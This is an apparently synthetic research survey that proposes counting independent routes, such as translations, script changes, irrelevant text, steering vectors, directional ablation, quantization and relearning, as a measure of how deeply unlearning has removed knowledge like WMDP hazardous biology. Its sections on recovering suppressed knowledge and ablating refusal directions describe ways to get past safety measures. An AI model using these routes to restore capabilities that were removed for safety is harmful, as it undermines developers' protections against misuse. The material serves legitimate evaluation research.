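# Counting independent routes to a suppressed capability as a measure of how deeply a model has unlearned it

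## What unlearning is, and why suppression can pass for removal

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Demand for it comes from privacy laws in Europe and California that let people ask for the deletion of their data, from publishers who object to models that can recite their books, and from developers who do not want to provide help with biological weapons. Existing methods lower test scores, but a low score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it is still in the model and a different kind of question or a small change to the model's internals can bring it out. A capability is suppressed if it no longer shows on the standard test but can still be brought out some other way. Counting the independent ways that still work would be one measure of how deeply the model has unlearned it.

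The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The reference model is trained without the forget set and shows what complete removal would look like. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) strictly defines exact unlearning as producing models with the same probability distribution as retraining on the retain set would. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs never give quite the same model. Approximate unlearning allows some stated distance between the two distributions. Retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive, so practical methods adjust the finished model's weights with a little further training.

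### Two benchmarks

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a test designed to make the reference model easy to train. It uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model first learns all 4,000 pairs and then has to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. Because a model can only have learned about them from these pairs, the reference model takes just one more round of fine-tuning, on the remaining authors.

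For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned model and the reference model, and its p-value is the forget quality. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are the same. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05 on the smallest forget set.

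*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method and a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of that set. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so that the test itself reveals little dangerous information. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. WMDP-Bio comes with no reference model. The knowledge to be removed is a field, scattered through training documents that nobody has listed. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores close to chance and keeps its general ability.

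### The main methods

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, lowering the probability of the right answer instead of raising it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why this tends to ruin the model. The updates do not shrink once an answer has become improbable, so the weights keep changing and the output soon turns to gibberish. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

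Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO) as the remedy. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. NPO minimizes (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), a weight that starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely. When β is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

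A simpler approach is to train the model to say that it does not know. Maini and colleagues paired the forget-set questions with a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and trained the model on these pairs and the retain set at the same time.

The remaining family works inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, several thousand in a model with seven billion parameters, and each layer uses the list to compute an update, which it adds to those numbers. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a vector in that space is an activation direction.

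Some directions are associated with a recognizable behavior, so we can interfere with the behavior directly. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length one, v is called a steering vector when we add a multiple of it to h during a forward pass. Replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes the part of h along v, which is called directional ablation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the right answer to a question, from the activations without changing the model.

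RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, picks one random direction, then trains the model so that activations on forget-set text, at one chosen layer, land near a fixed point along that direction. A penalty discourages changes to activations on other text. The later layers then receive activations from forget-set text that they cannot use. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But RMU changes the weights of just three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

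None of these training objectives includes the reference model. Each one suppresses one sign of the knowledge (the probability of an answer, the lack of a refusal, or the usual activations) without specifying what happens to the rest.

### What a low score leaves open

Imagine two models that scored 64% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and score 26% after it. On a thousand questions luck alone moves a guesser's score by a point or so in either direction, so both look like guessers. Now make the same small change to each, such as putting the questions in another language or ablating one activation direction. One model stays at 26%. The other goes up to 60%, which restores 34 of the 38 points it had lost, a gap recovered of 0.89. A translation contains no virology and neither does an ablation, so the knowledge must have been in that model all along. (Further training is a less clean test, because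 it can also teach.)

Testing a model's answers checks only its output, and quite different computations can produce the same output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes this using information theory. It splits the model into a backbone, which produces the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing only the decoder can leave almost no information about a sensitive fact in the output, but it doesn't change the amount in the hidden states, which depends only on the backbone. This proves that the output can lose information that the hidden states keep, but experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

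In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested unlearning on a translated version of TOFU. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model met the forgetting criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Bad translation is an unlikely explanation, because bilingual reviewers passed more than 93% of the sampled translations in every language. Failing the criterion means that the model still differs detectably from one never trained on TOFU's invented authors, which is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than reciting the facts would be. The result also comes from only one unlearning method and from invented facts learned late in training, which a model may store differently from what it learned in pretraining.

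*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports a comparison that superficially resembles the two imagined models. On one topic, gradient ascent and DPO, a form of preference training, both reduced a Qwen model's overlap with the forgotten answers to zero. An automated search for adversarial inputs then succeeded in 40% of attempts against the DPO model and in none against the gradient ascent model. But the overlap was only 0.062 before unlearning, so it had little room to fall. Gradient ascent is also the method most likely to wreck a model. In Lizzo and Heck's English baseline, it left Llama 3 with a utility score of zero. A wrecked model won't produce the forgotten answers by any route, so any measure of unlearning that considers only outputs will rate it highly.

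### Is it unlearning at all?

Yoon and colleagues think the field has caused some of this confusion by calling too many things unlearning. They would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, judged against the reference model. By that standard, gradient ascent and NPO are output suppression, RMU is obfuscation, and training a model to say it does not know is refusal. WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. TOFU is set up correctly, with a reference model, but several later studies dropped that model and scored only how little of the right answer came out. A blanket refusal gets a perfect score that way, even though a model that had never seen the data would often give a partly correct answer.

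Yoon and colleagues respond to several obvious objections. They grant that not answering may be enough when the only worry is what users of a deployed product might see, but not when the training influence has to be removed or the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model. To the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model, they answer that researchers should name the best available stand-in or make a weaker claim.

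Most of the literature uses "unlearning" in the wide sense, but the dispute over the definition matters less here than the need for a reference, because any count of surviving routes requires a baseline. On TOFU, the baseline is the reference model, which never saw the fictitious authors. If a route works equally well on that model, it isn't evidence of anything unlearning left behind. On WMDP-Bio, the usual baseline is 25%, the score expected from random guessing. That is probably too low, because a model that had never read a dangerous paper might still beat chance by knowing general biology.

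### Two senses of depth

The terms "shallow" and "deep" unlearning are also ambiguous. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) defines depth as how far the erasure reaches through the model's layers, and scores it from 0 to 1. Depth can also mean how few independent routes to the capability remain. These two measures can disagree, since a method might erase a fact from every layer when the question is in English but leave it untouched when the question is in Hindi. Lee and colleagues found that their score varies with the type of prompt, even within a single method.

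"Deep unlearning" has another established meaning. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) call a fact deeply unlearned when the model can no longer infer it from other facts it has kept. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out again if it still has the names of their parents. Wang and colleagues search for such chains of supporting facts, then remove a minimal set of facts that breaks them all. This meaning concerns reasoning from retained knowledge, whereas a suppressed capability is still in the model. However, their results show that closing every path can also change the model's answers about neighboring facts. With one method on a Gemma model, removing all the supporting facts raised the forgetting score from 0.387 to 0.999, but the share of answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same fell from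 0.926 to 0.196. Removing only the minimal set gave 0.583 and 0.844.

Under the counting proposal, unlearning is shallower the more independent routes to the capability survive. A route is a class of inputs, or a kind of change to activations or weights, that brings out the capability. No study seems to report such a count as its main unlearning score. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) comes close, with a benchmark that measures how much access remains in each of 174 languages. All 70 models treated with RMU leaked in at least one other language that qualified for the test, though the benchmark counts a language as open however slight the leak.

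Counting routes is useful because a single test may check only the route that training blocked. TOFU tests unlearning methods on the same questions used in their training, so a good score partly confirms that the training reached its own target. Lizzo and Heck therefore want benchmarks to report which "access paths" a claim of forgetting has survived. A count would also distinguish a model with one remaining route from a model in which nearly every route still works, which a pass on one test cannot do.

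A single surviving route may be enough to recover a suppressed capability. Suppose one model has one surviving route that recovers 0.95 of the gap, and another has twenty routes that each recover 0.1. By the count, the first model is far more deeply unlearned, but it is plainly the worse of the two for anyone worried about misuse. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by accepting a claim of removal only if the residual influence is below a threshold on every path on a declared list, rather than counting paths. That is the right rule for deciding whether a model can be trusted not to reveal a secret. A count could still be useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much repair work is left or how easily an outsider would find a route by chance, provided that it is reported with the gap recovered by the best single route.

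Counting routes would also require a clear definition of a route. Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters gave opposite results in Lizzo and Heck's test, which is some reason to call them two routes. Spanish and Italian gave the same result, and could be two routes or one.

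## What counts as a route, and when two routes are independent

Each route acts on the model's inputs, activations or weights. Asking questions in another language is an input route, applying a steering vector or a directional ablation is an activation route, and further training is a weight route.

Weight routes do not need an attacker, because developers often quantize a model before release, rounding its weights so that each takes up less memory. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, quantized a Llama model after gradient ascent had cut its WMDP-Bio score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and the score rose to 31.0%. Their explanation is that unlearning moves a typical weight by about a millionth, while the steps of the rounding grid are several hundred times larger, so rounding erases the changes. That can only be part of the explanation, because if rounding had undone all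 the changes, the score would have gone back to about 76%.

### When a route works

Five points is not much of a recovery, so the definition of a route needs a measure of success. The gap recovered is

g = (A_route − A_unlearned) / (A_original − A_unlearned),

where A_original and A_unlearned are the model's accuracy before and after unlearning, and A_route is the unlearned model's accuracy through the route. The route works if g ≥ τ, for a threshold τ chosen in advance.

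Suppose a model scored 73.2% originally and 28.0% after unlearning, and a route brings it back to 53.9%. The route has restored 25.9 of the 45.2 lost points, so g = 0.57. The route counts if τ is 0.5 but not if τ is 0.6. For the quantized Llama model, g is only 0.10. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model treated with RMU whose WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after very little training on retain-set data. It had scored 64.4% originally, so g = 0.94. The formula doesn't favor any particular value of τ, so it would be sensible to report the count at several.

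The formula becomes unreliable when unlearning has barely lowered the score. In a large set of experiments by Sadhu and colleagues, several popular methods lowered it by only 1.6 points on average. With a gap that small, a one-point gain by chance gives g = 0.63. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) avoids this problem with a related measure, the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that is still missing after further training. In the worked case, with chance at 25%, that share is 19.3/48.2, or 0.40. But this measure does not separate accuracy that a route restored from accuracy that unlearning never removed.

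A route can also score well by repairing the model in general. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had badly damaged a Zephyr model, and further training then raised its score on the forgotten material by 16.5 points. The same training raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so it mostly repaired general damage. Anyone counting routes should therefore measure general accuracy with and without each route. If general accuracy rises along with the score on the forgotten material, the gain in that score is poor evidence that the model was hiding this capability in particular.

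### Routes that supply the knowledge

A route is evidence about the unlearned model only if the knowledge comes from that model. Feng and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model that had not been through unlearning. They overfitted a copy to the WMDP-Bio test and used the copy to optimize a string of text. When they put this string in front of the questions, the original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. An unlearned model that made the same gain would appear to have retained suppressed knowledge.

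Feng and colleagues suspect that the string carried answers over from the overfitted copy. They estimate that such a string can hold at most about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to specify the right answers to 55% of the test. But the string could also have raised the score by making the model better at multiple-choice questions.

Further training raises the same worry. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved significantly, although it could not have known about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess the answers.

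For this reason, a route that works equally well on the reference model does not count. If it works less well there, subtracting the reference model's gain is a simple correction. Suppose the route in the worked case also lifts the reference model from 28% to 40%. Then 12 of the 25.9 points can be gained without hidden knowledge, and g falls from 0.57 to 0.31. WMDP-Bio has no reference model, so someone would have to find a stand-in, such as a similar model whose developers filtered biology out of its training data.

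### Surface form and orthogonality

Counting also requires a rule for deciding whether two working routes are separate. Four possible criteria, from weakest to strongest, are different surface form, orthogonal directions, no mutual effect under intervention, and disjoint causal paths.

One criterion is surface form, which counts any two classes of question that look different as two routes. It is easy to apply, and it is the only criterion available to someone who can see only the model's answers. But ten styles of paraphrase may all reach the same facts in the same way, which would make the count far too high. The count can also be too low, because questions that look alike may use different routes. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports an experiment with a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features. Ablating one French-specific feature in Gemma 3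 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact. Someone grouping tests by appearance might well have counted all the French ones as a single route.

Orthogonality applies to activation directions. Two directions r and v of length one are orthogonal if r·v = 0. Ablating v then has no effect on the component of the activation h along r, because

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h − (h·v)(r·v) = r·h.

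This criterion limits the count to at most d, since a d-dimensional space has no more than d mutually orthogonal directions. But d is in the thousands, and researchers have found hundreds of orthogonal steering vectors for a single behavior.

Near-orthogonality is even weaker evidence that two routes are independent. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so almost any two directions will look nearly orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which compares directions for pairs of languages in a Qwen model, allows for this and focuses on the pairs that depart from orthogonality. Small overlaps can still matter. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) attribute the gap between an ideal isolated intervention and its real effect to interference between almost orthogonal features. Their interventions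 became more isolated when they pushed the features closer to orthogonality.

### No mutual effect under intervention

The algebra above holds within a single layer, but a model has dozens. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens across layers. It studies how models refuse harmful requests rather than unlearning, but the same question about directions arises.

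Researchers took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a direction, v. They then used gradient descent to find a second direction, r, that also controls refusal and is orthogonal to v. On 128 harmful requests, they tracked the cosine between the activations and each direction across layers, with and without ablating the other direction. Ablating r weakened the activations' alignment with v in the later layers, and ablating v weakened their alignment with r. Each layer computes its update from the whole activation, so removing r can change what later layers add along v.

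Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x(l) be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and let x(l; −μ) be the activation at that layer in a run that ablates μ at every layer. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x(l), λ) = cos(x(l; −μ), λ) and cos(x(l), μ) = cos(x(l; −λ), μ).

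In other words, removing either direction leaves the other just as prominent as before.

A practical test must allow small differences rather than require exact equality, because ablation shortens the activation and so slightly raises its cosine with the directions that remain. If the cosine between x and μ is 0.3, ablating μ raises the cosine with an orthogonal λ by about 5%, even before any effect from later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues added the squared differences to their training objective and found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that v barely affects and that barely affects v. Repeating the search gave several such directions, and ablating several together overcame refusal more often than ablating one, as expected if they act on different mechanisms. However, the training penalized changes only at the last token of the prompt. It also aimed every direction at the same target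 answers, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

Another test is whether two interventions give the same result in either order. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applies it to two directions involved in moral judgments. Reversing the order changed the result by 0.719 on the study's scale, compared with an average of 0.915 for random pairs of directions. The study treats this as evidence of independence, but the evidence is weak because about one random pair in twelve showed a change at least as small. The test also fails to detect some dependent interventions, since two copies of the same intervention are completely dependent but give the same result in either order.

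Interference does not prove that two directions belong to one mechanism either. *Parasite Features* (2026) proposes that two directions should be independent if they track unrelated features of the training data, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb, and moving along one does not affect what the other does. But neither condition is necessary, because a model may have ways of offsetting interactions between the directions in normal operation. Ablation disrupts normal operation, so a count of routes based on interference could be too low.

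In principle, the same kind of test works for routes at different levels. Suppose questions in Hindi recover 0.6 of the gap, and so does a steering vector. We count them as two routes if each still recovers 0.6 after we close the other, and as one if closing one also closes the other. Interference will not always divide routes into separate groups. For example, A may interfere with B, and B with C, while A and C do not interfere with each other. The natural count is then two, the size of the largest set in which no pair interferes.

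### Disjoint paths and Menger's theorem

By the strictest criterion, two routes are independent if they share no part of the computation. In a graph of the network, the nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time. An edge runs from one component to another that uses its output. Two paths from the input to the behavior are disjoint if they share no edge.

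Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the largest number of disjoint paths between two points, meaning paths that share no edges, equals the smallest number of edges we have to cut to separate the points. Suppose the input feeds components A and B. A feeds C, B feeds both C and D, and C and D each feed the answer. Three paths lead to the answer: A–C, B–C and B–D. A–C and B–D are disjoint, but B–C shares its first edge with B–D and its last edge with A–C, so at most two paths are disjoint. Separating the input from the answer also takes at least two cuts, and cutting the two edges that leave the input is enough.

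If C and D feed another component, E, and only E feeds the answer, there are still three paths. But a single cut after E blocks all of them, so the number of independent routes falls to one.

The theorem is attractive for measuring unlearning because it could settle how many independent routes there are. Searching for routes gives only a lower bound, since a longer search might find more. A set of cuts that stops the behavior gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, no further search can change the count.

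Real language models fit this picture poorly. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so almost every component has an edge to every later one, and the graph has an enormous number of disjoint paths for any capability. If we instead draw the residual stream at each layer as a single node with one edge to the next, every path uses those same edges and the count is always one.

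Cuts in a model are also less final than cuts in a graph. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablates a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because after a cut at one layer, later layers can write the same component back. Redundancy can also make a cut ineffective. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit made almost no difference to the model's predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units. The paper recommends ablating directions instead, which removes a feature from all the units that carry it at once. The number of cuts needed therefore depends heavily on whether we cut units or directions.

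Finally, signals in a network can cancel or reinforce each other, and a behavior may need two paths at the same time. A version of Menger's theorem covers connections with different capacities, but not signals that cancel each other.

The picture may work better for very small networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reproduced standard unlearning methods in two-layer networks whose weights they could read directly. They could therefore examine whether unlearning had removed a concept or only inhibited its expression, which is much harder to establish in a large model.

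### What circuit studies measure

Several studies from 2026 look for the paths behind a forgotten answer, but none counts disjoint paths. They usually work with circuits, the components and edges that matter most for a behavior. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much the answer would change if they replaced the signal on each edge, then keep the edges with the largest effects.

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use circuits to predict which examples will be hard to unlearn. They record each example's circuit as a list of the edges it contains. They then measure its similarity to two reference circuits, s_E for examples that are easy to unlearn and s_H for hard ones. The difficulty score is

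(1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)),

which is 0 for a circuit identical to the easy reference and 1 for one identical to the hard reference. On TOFU, forget sets chosen for a high score lowered the effectiveness of unlearning by an average of 14.1 points across four methods, and sets chosen for a low score raised it by 3.3.

The circuits of hard examples used deeper edges, closer to the output, and their edges were more varied. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, which would fit hard examples having more routes. But they counted how often each edge appeared across many examples, so the same pattern could arise if each hard example had only one path and that path varied between examples.

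Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, come closer to testing a route. Their unlearning method suppresses selected attention paths, which carry information from earlier sensitive words to the text being generated. They swapped the signals on those paths between the original and unlearned versions of a Llama model and measured the average score on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP.

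| Model | Average WMDP score |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.62% |
| Original, with the selected paths suppressed | 36.37% |
| Original, with random paths suppressed | 57.09% |
| Unlearned | 27.65% |
| Unlearned, with the selected paths restored | 47.23% |
| Unlearned, with random paths restored | 28.82% |

Restoring the selected paths gives g = 0.63, compared with 0.04 for the same number of random paths, which is good evidence that the selected paths matter. However, Chen and colleagues tested them together, so they might contain one independent route or many. The restored signals also came from the original model, so they may have carried some of the knowledge themselves. Putting the same signals into a model that never had the knowledge would show how much they carried.

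To test whether unlearning has dismantled the original circuit, Sadhu and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the importance of the circuit's edges and divide by the edges' total importance before unlearning. A value near 0 means the circuit is intact. On a Qwen model that originally scored 80.3% on WMDP-Bio, the LUNAR method lowered the score to 65.8% and Sadhu and colleagues' own method lowered it to 61.7%. The accuracies are fairly close, but the circuit measure was 0.04 for LUNAR and 1.09 for their method.

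A high value is harder to interpret. On a Llama model, the measure reached 1.43 for a method that had also ruined the model's general knowledge. In a control run, Sadhu and colleagues applied their method to a random set of components instead of the circuit, and the measure still came to 0.74. Even if the circuit is completely dismantled, the model may still have another way to reach the same answer.

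*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines what remains after unlearning as the best recovery of the answer that any method in a given family can achieve. This is a maximum, so a model with one excellent route scores the same as a model with twenty. The paper's method also suppresses "routes", meaning modules that respond more strongly to forget-set text than to other text. It fixes the number of these modules in advance, so that number does not measure anything about the model.

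For large models, then, the strictest criterion that anyone can apply at present is that two routes have no mutual effect under intervention.

### Routes and the mechanisms that block them

The number of routes to a capability can easily be confused with the number of mechanisms that hold it back. Unlearning is shallower when more routes survive, whereas additional mechanisms may make it more robust.

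Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning creates one shared "inhibitor" for the whole forget set, so retraining on part of that set removes the inhibitor and restores the rest too. They instead split the forget set into parts and unlearn them in stages. With three parts, the model first unlearns A while keeping B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If each stage creates its own inhibitor, retraining on B should leave the one that covers only A in place.

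In a toy classification task, ordinary unlearning reduced accuracy on two groups of data to almost zero, but relearning the second group brought the first back to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same relearning brought the first back to only 30%. On WMDP, relearning the last of three parts from questions brought the first back to 43% with ordinary RMU but only 26%, about chance, with the layered version. Relearning from raw text instead raised that 26% to 36%. The protection also worked in only one direction, since relearning the first part brought the last back to 45% with ordinary RMU and 50% with the layered version. Qian and colleagues infer the inhibitors from such patterns and have not isolated them inside a language model.

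The number of routes found can differ from the number of mechanisms hiding a capability. If one inhibitor hides it, an unusual phrasing, a steering vector and a little retraining may all work by disabling that inhibitor, so three routes that differ in surface form depend on the same mechanism. If two mechanisms each hide the capability completely, disabling only one leaves it hidden, and testing one change at a time will find no routes. RMU may be somewhere in between. The blog post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes a shallow mechanism that floods the residual stream with junk, and a deeper one that keeps some of the knowledge out of reach even after the junk is removed.

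Extra mechanisms make unlearning sturdier only if the rest still work when one fails, and a count of mechanisms doesn't show whether they do. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, but ablating just one is often enough to make the model answer a harmful request. Each direction is therefore a separate way in rather than an extra layer of protection.

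## Counting the forms of question that still draw out the knowledge

Someone who can only ask a model questions and read its answers has to count routes by the surface form of the question. They ask for one fact in many ways and see which still work after unlearning. Lizzo and Heck call these ways access paths and propose testing at three levels: the original questions, versions that change the form but keep the meaning, and deliberate attacks. A count of question forms belongs to the second level, so it leaves out attacks in which an optimizer searches for the input.

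### Building a panel of forms

A panel of question forms tests a single fact, changing one thing about the question at a time. For example, the fact might be that Ana Reyes, an invented novelist, lives in Lima.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "What is Ana Reyes's home city?" instead of "Where does Ana Reyes live?" |
| Format | A blank to fill in, or four cities to choose from |
| Language | The same question in Hindi |
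| Script | The Hindi question in Latin letters |
| Number of facts | "On which continent does Ana Reyes live?" |
| Task | Judging whether a sentence about her home is true, instead of naming the city |

Each question then has to pass two checks. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark built from public databases of facts, discards any question that contains its own answer and any that the model could not answer before unlearning. Without the second check, a form of question that the original model could not handle would look like a route that unlearning had closed.

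*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained a Qwen model on the facts about its invented authors in one language at a time. After training in English, the model scored 93 out of 100 on the forget set in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages, so a low score in Turkish after unlearning would be little evidence of unlearning. When the researchers asked in German but told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently process the German questions and retrieve the facts, but failed to express them in German. A panel should therefore vary the language of the question and the language of the answer separately.

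Since forms of question differ so much in difficulty, it makes sense to compare accuracy on each form before and after unlearning. If multiple-choice accuracy falls from 70% to 40% and guessing scores 25%, the model keeps 15 of its 45 points above chance, or a third. If accuracy on open questions falls from 50% to 25%, with guessing near zero, the model keeps half, so open questions are the better route to the knowledge even though their final score is lower.

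### Formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, built a benchmark around 200 well-known people. It tests the same knowledge in four formats: ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions that require the model to spell out its answer one character at a time. The benchmark measures the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. For Llama 3, the table lists how far each method lowered that probability, with the fall for people the model should have remembered in brackets.

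| Method | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Training to refuse | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| ROCR | 71% (3%) | 60% (8%) | 25% (3%) | 29% (2%) |

Refusal training and DPO both train on question-answer pairs, and they work best on questions in that format. The bracketed figures suggest that much of this success comes from the model refusing questions in general, since refusal training also nearly halved the probability of right answers about people outside the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text and lower the probability of particular tokens. A model can therefore become unlikely to answer "1947" but still pick the correct option, A, because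 training did not target the letter A.

Part of the gap between formats arises because a model that knows nothing still gives each option letter an equal share of the probability, so a multiple-choice score cannot fall as far as the probability of an open answer. General damage to the model can distort the comparison in the other direction, by making open answers less likely even for facts the model was meant to keep. In a Mistral model, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the people the model was meant to forget and by 72% for those it was meant to remember.

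ROCR, Ye and colleagues' own method, edits the weights so that the model's internal representation of one person turns into that of another. This edit should work however someone phrases the question. On Llama 3, ROCR did better than the other methods in every format, but its effect still ranged from 25% to 71%.

These four formats are probably not independent routes. Filling in a blank and choosing an option both require the model to find the same fact, and differ mainly in how the model expresses it. If unlearning blocks only the last step, one surviving path through most of the network can let several formats still draw out the fact.

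### Rewording and irrelevant text

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on reworded versions of WMDP-Bio. One of them, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had lowered a Zephyr model's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. Seventeen changes to the form of the questions then had very uneven effects. Four kinds of rewriting and ten translations left accuracy between 28% and 33%. Irrelevant text added to the question raised accuracy to about 40% in two of the languages tried and to 57.3% in a third.

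The best of these forms recovers about 0.75 of the gap, and the other two recover just over 0.25 each. The count is therefore one at a threshold of 0.5 and three at 0.25. But all three forms add irrelevant text and probably disturb the same mechanism, so one is the more sensible count at either threshold. The failed translations are weaker evidence of closed routes, because Zephyr is mainly an English model and may have done badly on them even before unlearning.

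RMU held up much better, as did TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering. On the same kind of panel, Zephyr treated with RMU stayed between 27% and 33%, and a Llama 3 model treated with TAR never rose above 31%. With so many forms tried, the best one will score a couple of points above the baseline by chance alone. TAR also lowered the model's general ability, and Jang and colleagues suspect that some of its robustness comes from that loss.

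RMU's result depends on how we score replies that are not one of the four answer letters. Only about 40% of the model's replies were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters, which put accuracy at about 30% across all questions. The higher accuracy of the well-formed replies could mean that the model still has knowledge that RMU hides by disrupting the output. It could also arise because the questions that least resemble hazardous biology may be both the least disrupted and the easiest.

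Even if no form of question in a panel draws out the knowledge, a form outside the panel still might. RMU passed this panel, but *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* tried far more languages and found that it leaked.

### Languages and scripts

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) is the fullest study of languages as routes. Its translated TOFU has seven forms: English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi, Chinese, Hindi in Latin letters and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each translated version for the author's identity, the facts and the correctness of the answer.

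Lizzo and Heck then unlearned 20 authors in one language and tested the model in the others. In the three multilingual models they compared most closely, only their method, UNLEARN, met the forgetting criterion even when unlearning and testing were both in English. UNLEARN finds a small set of directions in the weights that carry the knowledge, adjusts them to spare related tasks, and subtracts them. Lizzo and Heck report the following forget quality for Llama 3, where a value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting.

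| Language of the test | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.00165 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, own script | 0.0396 | 0.154 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.0896 |

Unlearning in English left one form that failed the criterion, while unlearning in Hindi left four. Lizzo and Heck think this is probably because English makes up more of the training data. The counts also depend on the cutoff. If we lower it to 0.05, Hindi in Latin letters passes after unlearning in Hindi, which reduces the failures from four to three. If we raise it to 0.2, the failures after unlearning in English increase from one to three.

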